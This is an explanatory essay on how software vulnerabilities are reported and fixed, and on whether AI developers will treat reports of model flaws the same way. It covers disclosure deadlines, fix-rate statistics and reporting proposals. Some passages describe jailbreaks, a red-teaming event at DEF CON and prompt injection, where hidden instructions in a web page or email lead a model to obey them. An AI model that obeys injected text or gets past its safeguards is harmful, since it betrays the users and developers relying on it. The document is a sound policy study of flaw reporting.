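# What software vulnerability disclosure data predicts about how AI developers will handle flaw reports

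## How software flaws are reported, fixed and published

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone break a security rule, for instance by reading another user's data. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the vendor (the company or volunteer project that makes the software), and later the public, about such a weakness. Vendors find many vulnerabilities themselves, but outsiders such as academics, hobbyists, paid specialists and employees of rival firms also find many. Outsiders usually cannot fix what they find, because only the vendor can change the product and send the change to its users. They report it instead, and what happens next depends largely on the vendor.

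Researchers and vendors have argued for more than 25 years about how software flaws should be reported, fixed and published. During that time they have recorded who replied to reports, how long repairs took and which reports produced no result. Developers of AI models now receive related reports about models that leak data or give dangerous answers. Because the software record is much longer than their own, it is the obvious basis for predicting how they will behave, provided one knows how reports are handled and which of the usual statistics are misleading.

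### The path of one report

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher discovers that a malformed image file can make a phone run code hidden in it. The flaw is in an image library, software that one company writes and several phone makers build into their products.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports for decades. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC notes elsewhere that phases can come out of order or recur.

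Our researcher writes down which versions have the flaw, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could do with it, and sends this privately to the library's maker. Telling the vendor first and publishing later, after a fix or an agreed time, is called coordinated disclosure. The first delay comes when the vendor doesn't reply, perhaps because the address is dead or the message is sitting in a customer-support queue. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and passes them to vendors, sets a timetable for this in its *Disclosure Policy*. It waits five business days for an acknowledgement, tries again, waits five more, and may then go through an intermediary. If the vendor still doesn't respond, ZDI may publish fifteen business days after the first contact.

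If the vendor replies, an engineer has to confirm the report by reproducing the fault. The vendor may decide that the researcher is wrong or that the behaviour is intended. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, closes each report as Fixed, Working as Intended or Won't Fix. Once the vendor confirms a bug, the fix waits behind other work.

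A fix can take an afternoon or several months to write, and the first attempt may not fully fix the flaw. Tim Willis of Project Zero complained in the team's 2020 policy that vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", which let attackers revive an exploit with small changes. ZDI treats a faulty patch as a new case with a shorter deadline of 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on how severe the bug is and whether attackers are using it.

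If the library's maker releases a sound fix on day 40, the phones stay vulnerable until each phone maker ships a system update containing the new library and each owner installs it. Willis (2025) named the wait for the phone maker's update the "upstream patch gap". The patch gap is the time between a fix being available and users having it installed. It carries its own danger because attackers study patches to work out what they repaired. When software runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can update it for everyone at once, which mostly removes the wait for users to install the fix. Many AI models reach their users that way.

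Publication is supposed to come last. The researcher or the vendor issues an advisory, a public notice of the flaw and its remedy, often with technical details that other researchers can learn from.

### Channels and the public identifier

The simplest way to report a flaw is through a security contact, an email address or web form that the vendor monitors. Many vendors also publish a disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test and report and how the vendor will respond. Reports that the policy accepts as valid are described as "in scope". Some policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules.

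A bug bounty programme pays for valid reports. Vendors run most of these programmes, and may hire a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to manage the rewards. ZDI instead buys the vulnerability before reporting it, according to TechTarget, so the vendor does not decide whether the finder gets paid.

A coordinator, of which CERT/CC is the best known, is a neutral body that passes reports to vendors and manages the timing of publication. Reporters turn to a coordinator when a vendor won't answer, or when a bug affects so many vendors that one person cannot reach them all. CERT/CC may turn away a valid report because the severity is low or staff are short, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

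Once a vulnerability is public, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it an ID, such as CVE-2016-7613, and a short record, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Hundreds of organisations can issue these IDs, and many of them are vendors. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first opportunity to assign an ID to the organisation whose remit fits best, often the vendor itself. If the vulnerability is already public and that organisation declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher-level body decides, so a vendor can delay an ID for a bug in its own product but has trouble preventing one.

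The CVE list is large and growing fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 97,664 new entries for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

### How the quarrel over secrecy ended in deadlines

Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) describes two approaches to disclosing flaws. Under "responsible" disclosure, the researcher told the vendor privately and published the details only after the vendor had dealt with the flaw. Under "full" disclosure, the researcher gave everyone, including the vendor, all the details at the same time. Supporters of secrecy argued that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers exploit it. Their opponents replied that attackers might well know about the flaw already, and that a vendor under no pressure can take as long as it likes to fix it.

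For over a decade before 2014, Google's researchers let vendors set the timing. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and that some never came. Project Zero is describing its own motives, but ZDI had a similar backlog. When ZDI introduced its first deadline, which gave vendors six months, about 120 of the vulnerabilities it had reported were still unfixed, and some were three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*.

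This compromise predates both programmes' deadlines. In October 2000 Shawn Hernan of CERT/CC wrote to Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that the centre would publish every vulnerability reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) allowed earlier publication if attackers were already using the bug, and later publication if the fix meant changing an established standard. Those who favoured secrecy also got part of what they wanted, because CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to use a vulnerability, as Government Technology reported at the time. The centre still uses the 45-day deadline. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says this is hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit is unlikely to help.

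Others set their own deadlines. In 2010 several Google engineers called for critical vulnerabilities to be fixed within 60 days and, as iTnews reported, urged researchers to set a deadline for every bug they submitted. ZDI later cut its deadline from six months to 120 days, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*.

Google launched Project Zero on 15 July 2014 (Evans, 2014, *Announcing Project Zero*), and the team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In January 2015 it caused a row by publishing details of a Windows vulnerability shortly before Microsoft's patch was due, after Google reportedly refused to wait two more days (Threatpost, *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*). The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that committed to releasing a patch within that time.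 Google (2015) defended 90 days as a middle course between CERT/CC's 45 and ZDI's 120, an argument that rests more on convention than on evidence about how long repairs take.

Two later revisions dealt with the patch gap. In 2020 Project Zero began waiting until day 90 to publish, even if the fix arrived on day 20, hoping that vendors would release fixes early to give users time to install them. Willis (2021) saw no significant shift in how fast vendors produced patches, and vendors kept objecting that details came out before most users had updated. The 2021 policy, "90+30", gave vendors 90 days to make the fix. If they met that limit, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix to give users time to install it, so a fix on day 40 meant publication on day 70. If a vendor missed the deadline and had no grace period, Project Zero published the details immediately.

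Willis expected to shorten both periods soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022. But the 90+30 policy lasted until November 2026, when Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and announced that it would cut the total to 60 days and then to 30 (Silvanovich 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*).

### Four measures, and how they mislead

The acknowledgement rate is the share of reports that the vendor replies to. The fix rate is the share of reported problems that the vendor repairs, within a time limit if one is stated. Time to fix is the number of days from the report to a repair that reaches users. Deadline adherence is the share of reports whose fix arrives before the reporter's disclosure deadline.

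The share of flaws fixed by a deadline depends on which fixes and reports are counted. From February 2015 to July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 reports under its 90-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and 60 became public with no patch. The team's headline figure of 96.9% fixed under deadline includes the grace period; without it, the figure is 84.5%. Both percentages cover only reports with the status "New" or "Fixed", so they exclude reports marked "WontFix", which the vendor refused to act on. Project Zero says disagreements with vendors about severity are rare, so the exclusion probably has little effect on its figures, but it would have a large effect for a company that rejected half the reports it received.

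Time to fix has a worse problem, because it can't be calculated for a bug that nobody has fixed. If two vendors each received ten reports on the same day, a comparison of their fix times 300 days later would leave out every bug that was still unfixed.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy bugs, days to fix | 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40 | 20, 25, 30, 30, 35, 40 |
| Four hard bugs, days to fix | still open | 100, 110, 130, 140 |
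| Average over fixed bugs | 30 days | 66 days |
| Fix rate at 90 days | 60% | 60% |
| Fix rate at 300 days | 60% | 100% |

Vendor A looks more than twice as fast as Vendor B only because it abandoned the hard cases. Each hard case that Vendor B fixed raised its average. An average time to fix is therefore of little use without the fix rate.

Google's early figures show this effect. In February 2015 it reported that of the 154 Project Zero bugs fixed so far, vendors had fixed 85% within 90 days. For the 73 bugs both filed and fixed after 1 October 2014, the figure was 95%. Both figures leave out unfixed bugs. The second is less reliable because a bug filed in December, for example, could be counted only if its vendor had fixed it by mid-February, which was within the 90-day deadline. Vendors may have sped up that winter, but comparing the two figures cannot establish whether they did.

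Recent reports cause a milder version of the same problem. Project Zero's public list, updated on 3 November 2026, includes reports sent to Apple on 30 October, with deadlines on 28 January 2027. After four days, it was too early to judge how Apple had handled them. Counting such reports as unfixed is unfair to the vendor, but leaving out all open reports makes the vendor look better than it is, as Vendor A's average did. The simple remedy is to count only reports filed at least 90 days ago, whether or not they have been fixed.

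A better method, borrowed from medical trials, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes each report for as long as it was under observation. For each day on which a fix arrives, *d* is the number of fixes that day and *n* is the number of reports still open and under observation just before. The estimated share of reports still open after any given day is the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) for every such day so far.

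Suppose a vendor has ten reports and fixes four on day 20, counting from each report's arrival. Two others arrived only 30 days ago and are still open. Of the remaining four, the vendor fixes two on day 60 and leaves two open past day 90. After day 20, the share still open is 6/10. On day 60, only four reports are under observation and the vendor fixes half of them, so the share falls to 6/10 × 1/2, or 30%. The vendor therefore fixes an estimated 70% of reports within 90 days. Counting the two new reports as failures would give 60%, and ignoring all open reports would give 100%. The method assumes that new reports resemble old ones, which is doubtful in a year when the number of reports doubles.

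### Vulnerabilities and flaws in AI models

The CVE rules define a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone can read, change or block what they should not. "Flaw" is a broader term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet.

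If a mistake in a medical chatbot's web server lets one customer open another's stored conversations, that is a familiar kind of vulnerability. It breaks a security rule, and an engineer can find the faulty code. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug when asked in a less widely spoken language, the flaw is in the model. No one has broken in, and the server is working as its programmers intended. The CVE rules forbid refusing a CVE ID merely because the product uses AI, but they also advise against treating behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability. The server flaw could therefore get a CVE ID, but the dosing flaw most likely would not.

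## The view that AI developers will follow the path software vendors took

Someone who finds a flaw like the chatbot's dosing advice has no established place to report it. Some people think this is temporary. They argue that software vendors were once just as unprepared for reports from outsiders, and that the tools that changed vendors should also work on AI developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for borrowing those tools.

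*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al., 2025) has 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Two of the other organisations, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, sell the kind of programme the paper recommends.

### Why developers need outside reports

Shayne Longpre, the paper's lead author, called the companies' internal testing teams "phenomenal" in a talk of the same title, but argued that they have too much to cover (Longpre, 2025). He estimated that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and a testing team probably lacks a fluent speaker of each. Users also include doctors and lawyers, who may recognise a bad answer that an engineer would accept. Some flaws appear only once a model is in wide use, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*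 (2025).

Longpre says people who find such a flaw tend to email a single company, post it on social media before someone else does, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it. He told Stanford HAI that the emailed reports tend to disappear, that the posts amount to public shaming, and that neither ensures a repair. He gives no figures for how many reports end each way.

At the same companies, a researcher who finds an ordinary security vulnerability usually has a safe harbour, a platform that sorts the reports and a chance of being paid. Longpre said Google alone paid out $12 million in a year. He said outsiders had none of these protections for most other flaws in AI systems, although OpenAI and Anthropic were starting to build reporting channels.

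Some researchers also fear punishment. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. A suspension can end a project, because most leading models can't be used without an account. The paper's broader account of researchers' fears comes from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, a sample they admit is imperfect.

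### The three calls

In the 2025 paper, Longpre and Appel first call for a standard flaw report and rules of engagement for the people who file it. They say the report should identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, they also want a measure of how often the bad answer appears. A single screenshot of the dosing chatbot would show only that the error can happen. In an invented example, a report that the model recommended a dangerous dose in 46 of 200 test questions would give the developer a rate of 23% to check and compare with the rate after a fix. Under the rules of engagement, researchers should avoid harming users and protect their privacy.

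Longpre and Appel's second call is for developers to run disclosure programmes that accept safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security problems. Bounties that cover AI systems often accept only the latter. Reporters should be able to file anonymously and still talk to the developer while it works on a fix, which a plain email address does not allow. The programme should also include a safe harbour that protects reporters from both lawsuits and account suspensions.

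The third call is for shared infrastructure that sends each report to every developer it concerns. Many flaws are transferable, meaning they appear in models from several developers. For example, the same jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, may also work on rival models. The finder currently has to tell each company separately. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The 2025 paper proposes a coordination centre to do this routing, and some of its authors have since built FLARE-AI as a first step.

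Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, a co-author, argues on the company's website that all three ideas have worked in software. Ellis cites Disclose.io, which gave companies standard legal wording for their disclosure policies and, in Ellis's view, helped make such policies normal.

### From a proposal to a forecast

The paper sets out what developers should do, which is different from predicting what they will do. Longpre came closer to a prediction when he told Stanford HAI that software companies once "didn't want to hear about security bugs either". Turning that remark into a forecast takes three premises and a conclusion:

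1. Software vendors once resisted outsiders' reports.
2. Outside pressure and cheaper reporting made them more willing to accept reports and fix flaws.
3. AI developers now face similar pressure, and reporting to them is getting cheaper.
4. AI developers will therefore change in the same way.

There is good evidence that vendors resisted. An essay circulated on the Information Security News mailing list in 2001 describes an industry that had ignored security and belittled vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who launched Microsoft's first bug bounties, recalls on Luta Security's website that about three years before the launch, Microsoft executives had vowed never to pay researchers. Microsoft was already getting several hundred thousand reports a year without paying for them. Netscape had offered $500 a bug in 1995, but by Moussouris's account little changed until Google began paying for Chrome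 bugs in 2010.

It is harder to establish why vendors changed. The 2001 essay credits full disclosure with turning the industry into one that fixes vulnerabilities as fast as it can. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a related argument in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, where he doubted that companies would spend money fixing flaws that stayed secret. Both arguments come from people who wanted more publication, and neither separates its effect from that of other pressures, such as customers' losses to attacks. The people reporting flaws were also changing. *Wearing Many Hats*, by Goerzen and Coleman, traces how hackers in the 1990s made themselves acceptable as security professionals, partly by negotiating how they would publish what they found. Vendors may have become friendlier partly because these hackers had become easier to deal with.

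The case for making reporting easier is also mixed. In HackerOne's *New Data Reveals Trust Gap Between Hackers and Organizations* (2023), hackers' top reason for not reporting a vulnerability was the lack of a clear channel. That suggests that better channels bring in more reports, though not that vendors act on them. Reporting can even become so easy that it burdens the recipient. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, writes that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after a flood of such reports.

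Vendors' resistance also persisted. In *Recent Developments in Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2011) wrote that an "uneasy truce" between researchers and vendors seemed to be breaking down. In HackerOne's 2023 data, 52% of security professionals said they would rather live with undiscovered vulnerabilities than work with hackers. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) recounts how a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched Windows vulnerabilities in May 2026 after a failed attempt to work with Microsoft. Microsoft accused the researcher of enabling crime and hinted at involving the police, then said it had no intention of pursuing people who publish security research. If AI developers do follow the software path, they can expect their relationship with researchers to end up workable most of the time, with occasional serious fights.

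Pressure already shows signs of working on AI developers. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, who still found the wording ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter asking for such protection across the industry, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

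Government pressure may have achieved more. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reportedly led the US government to suspend access to it within days of its launch. Anthropic then opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone may use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and reporters may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. For jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic kept a closed programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does. If they are right, the episode supports the forecast, but it fits equally well with the more cynical view that developers act only when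 inaction would harm them.

The forecast also depends on the unstated assumption that developers can fix the reported flaws they want to fix. Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the forecast.

| Claim | Evidence that can test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure changed software vendors | Fix times with and without a publication deadline | Deadlines make little difference |
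| Cheaper reporting changed software vendors | Results from bounties and coordinators | More reports arrive, but vendors repair no more flaws |
| AI developers respond to similar pressure | How often they accept and answer reports | They still turn away reports about model behaviour |
| A willing developer can fix the flaw | Repair times for models, and whether the repairs last | Flaws return or stay open despite real effort |

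### Advantages that early software vendors lacked

A developer that runs a model on its own servers largely avoids the patch gap. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google disagrees and says such problems need long-term work, so running the model centrally guarantees that a fix can be delivered quickly, but not that one exists. A fix on the developer's servers also doesn't reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

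At least one early AI case followed much the same course as a software disclosure. In late 2023, researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could be made to output pieces of personal information from its training data. They worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before publishing it, according to WIRED's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025).

AI developers have also taken up bounties early. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre and colleagues) lists programmes at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI had one by 2023, the year after it released ChatGPT, and raised its top reward to $172,000 in November 2026, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to build their own systems for running bounties, because Bugcrowd and HackerOne already had them. HackerOne has since written a safe harbour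 for AI research that builds on its earlier one for security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

Most of these programmes grew out of software security and mainly pay for security vulnerabilities. They show that AI developers handle software bugs the way software companies do, but they are weaker evidence of how developers will handle flaws in model behaviour. Many would not cover the dosing flaw, for example. The forecast holds only if developers extend the same treatment to model behaviour, and so far they have done this for only a few kinds of flaw.

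### Large vendors and trusted reporters

The first objection is that the software record describes unusually favourable cases. Much of the best data comes from Project Zero and ZDI, which are well known to vendors and report many of their findings to large companies. Sabens (2019) reports in *Of ISOs and Attorneys* having worked on about 3,500 disclosures for ZDI before a vendor contacted its legal department. Other researchers seem less confident. In a US government survey that Simpson cites, 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. When MIT researchers found flaws in the voting app Voatz in 2020, the company denied the findings and withdrew its legal protections for independent researchers.

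The mix of reporters can greatly change a forecast. Suppose that within 90 days a vendor fixes 85% of the flaws that well-known teams report, but only 40% of those that strangers report. If strangers send 90% of the reports, the vendor fixes 44.5% of all reported flaws in that time (0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 40%). A forecast based only on the well-known teams' data would be nearly twice that.

A record drawn from large vendors is a reasonable guide to the leading AI companies, which answers part of the objection. Google, Microsoft and Meta are large software vendors themselves, and the other leading AI companies are not small. The record is a poor guide to a start-up or a volunteer group that releases a model.

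The question of trusted reporters is harder, and Longpre and colleagues raised a version of it themselves in 2024. They described a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its researcher programmes, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. They would probably reply that their proposals are meant to correct this kind of favouritism. The safe harbour they want depends on what researchers did, regardless of who they are, and the company would not be the sole judge of whether they acted in good faith. A standard report would also help, because strangers and famous teams would submit their evidence in the same form.

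This is a good defence of the proposals, but it gives less support to the forecast. If strangers need new protections to be treated as Project Zero is, then Project Zero's fix rates cannot be used to predict how AI developers will treat strangers before those protections exist. Even a good reputation may count for less in AI. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He reports that the developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe they are and don't guarantee to act on them. The software figures are probably too optimistic a guide to how AI developers will handle reports from people they have never heard of.

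## The view that model flaws are too different from software bugs

A more basic objection is that the software figures don't apply to model flaws at all. If the only problem were that vendors treat strangers worse than they treat Project Zero, a forecaster could lower the figures to account for it. But a software vendor that gets a good report can reproduce the fault, see which rule it breaks, fix the code and release the update. When the flaw is in a model's behaviour, any of those steps may fail, even if the developer wants to help.

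Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) make this argument in detail in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They admire software disclosure and want an equivalent for AI, but they think the existing process would need large changes first.

### Four differences

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. Suppose the dosing chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question 2% of the time. An engineer who asks it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98²⁰), and needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the error. If the engineer then attempts a repair and gets 149 safe answers in a row, the error rate is probably below 2%, but it may not be zero. Software has intermittent bugs too, but an engineer who finds the cause in the code can be fairly sure the fix worked.

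Users also expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use to the vendor and even thousands may only call for new training data. But a reliable method of getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Developers won't tolerate some other errors even once, and someone has to decide where each report falls between these extremes. If the model runs on the developer's servers, outsiders often can't tell which version they tested, and they can't reproduce the problem once the developer has changed the model.

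It is also harder to say what rule a model broke. Few programs have a complete written specification, but security engineers broadly agree that one customer shouldn't be able to read another's data. People agree much less about what counts as hate speech. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the models Facebook uses to moderate posts under an intricate rulebook. A reporter can collect mistakes that look damning but are within the system's normal error rate. Facebook could also reject a sound report by replying that the system is working within its limits, and outsiders couldn't check.

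Even when everyone agrees that a model has a flaw, there may be no single line of code to correct. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers normally prevent this by sending their own command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as an instruction. In a similar attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads it obeys them. But David C warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, on the website of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre thinks defenders may never fully eliminate this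 kind of attack and should concentrate on limiting the damage. Developers can retrain a model or put a filter in front of it, and they have repaired some reported flaws, but a flaw that is absent from one version can return in the next.

A model can hurt people without anyone breaching its security. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers containing case law that a chatbot had made up. The incidents harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, although no attacker was involved and the software had no vulnerability in the usual sense.

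Vendors give much the same reasons for turning reports away. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and read every disclosure policy they could find. Among the vendors that ruled out some AI problems, eight cited too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problems don't reproduce reliably, and two said they couldn't patch them. These numbers are small, and a vendor that didn't want to pay for reports might give the same reasons. Still, they suggest that the differences between model flaws and software bugs affect how companies handle reports.

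### Model cards and a panel for disputes

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose "coordinated flaw disclosure" to deal with the missing specification. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This definition is narrower than FLARE-AI's because it depends on what the developer has written down.

The developer would publish an extended model card, a document describing the whole system, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the developer states what the system is for and, where possible, how well it should perform. One sample card, for a program that detects malicious files, gives a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for customers with more than 100 devices. Under "scope", the developer lists known problems it can't or won't fix in the next year. A report is valid if it shows the system falling short of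 its card. The same behaviour could therefore be a flaw in one company's product and acceptable in another's.

Suppose the dosing chatbot's model card states that it answers health questions in 40 languages, with dangerous errors in at most 1% of answers. A reporter sends the developer 200 questions in one of those languages, 46 of which got dangerous answers.

1. In triage, the developer checks that the questions and answers support the report. They do.
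2. In review, the developer decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent. It accepts that health questions are in scope, but rejects the report on statistical grounds. The reporter chose drugs with easily confused names, so the 23% error rate doesn't reflect what ordinary users see.
3. The reporter appeals to an independent panel, which asks the developer for better data. The developer draws 1,000 real health questions in that language at random. The panel can examine them in confidence, since they include private conversations.

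If 31 of the 1,000 answers are dangerous, the true rate is around 3%. The reporter exaggerated the problem, but the developer is still missing its own target, so the panel recognises the flaw and the developer has to start work on it. If only six are dangerous, the rejection stands.

The result depends on the 1% figure in the card. A developer that never mentioned health could have called the report out of scope. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the developer intended. The panel would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm is, and could recommend a change to the card, temporary safeguards or publication. But developers would still have to agree to write precise cards and accept the panel's rulings, and a developer that expects trouble has a good reason to promise very little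 in its card. Cattell and colleagues note that cards have no common standard and that Mistral's, for a base model meant for other companies to build on, was too sparse for their process.

They tested part of the scheme in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety filter. McGregor and colleagues write that 495 people filed 200 reports and won $7,400. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but representatives of OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports, and volunteers helped participants argue their case. The event therefore tested the reporting format and the use of a model card much better than it tested independent judgement.

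The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained only one example of a known kind of failure. One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, kept submitting single prompts that got past the safeguards. One working exploit is normally enough for a software report, but the judges wanted evidence of systematic failure. They added a $50 prize for interesting single prompts, alongside the $500 prize for systematic ones, but had to stop paying it for jailbreaks by the end of the first day because people could mass-produce them. After several discussions with the judges, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350. This suggests that outsiders can learn to write good reports, though few developers will have staff to teach them in person.

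Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Readers could take its model card to endorse that use. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice, but this didn't stop the model from giving it. A software vendor usually couldn't count a bug as fixed after only editing the manual. If AI developers count such changes as repairs, their fix rates won't be comparable with those for software.

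Judging the reports also took a lot of effort. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each one to a small peer review, and the panel had to consult legal experts. The researchers expect reports from the general public to be more varied and to need more specialists.

### When publication helps defenders

The software process relies on eventual publication, and whether that makes people safer depends on what attackers and defenders can do with the information. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may trap the first intruder but not anyone who has seen it or heard about it. So secrecy is most useful when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and can't tell others. Most computer systems are in the opposite situation, since hackers can probe them thousands of times with little effort and post what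 they find.

Peter Swire, a law professor, developed this into a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. It sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

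Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users need to protect themselves, no one can reach them without also alerting attackers, and no authority can impose the defence on everyone. In practice, it can be hard to classify a case. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that defenders struggle to estimate how much attackers learn and make bad decisions when they underestimate it. Swire agreed that the estimate was often hard.

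A jailbreak of a model that runs on its developer's servers doesn't fit this scheme well. Attackers can try it as often as they like, see at once whether it works and share it in a single post, so it is unlikely to stay secret. But publishing it doesn't help defenders much either, because only the developer can change the model, and it could have learned of the jailbreak privately. Publication makes more sense for a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or for a flaw that transfers to other models. Even then, it helps only if the people who learn of the flaw can do something about it.

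Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders because vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the problem, and it reaches users easily. They also accept the old argument against secrecy, that attackers may find the same bug themselves.

Other fields don't have these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Publishing was normal in his field, computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be similarly hard to fix. When criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a voice they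 know, which no one can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" is about publishing research such as OpenAI's text generator GPT-2, so its argument doesn't fully apply to flaw reports. A developer can change a hosted model centrally, which favours defence by the paper's own criteria, but even people with no skill can use a ready-made jailbreak. The paper also leaves out benefits other than security. Swire thought openness made system owners more accountable, and that monopolies and government agencies tend to keep more secret than is good for society.

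This matters for the software forecast because disclosure deadlines are based on the assumption that the vendor can produce a fix in time. If a developer can't repair a flaw in 90 days, publishing the details on day 90 gives attackers the method and users little protection. A responsible reporter may then hesitate to publish, and a developer that knows this has less reason to hurry.

### The reply that only the outcome matters

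Some people think the four differences are irrelevant. Piao and colleagues describe an "outcome-oriented" view, in which any failure that breaks a security rule is a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. Under this view, a vendor should fix a leak of a customer's private data whether the attacker used a database query or a prompt.

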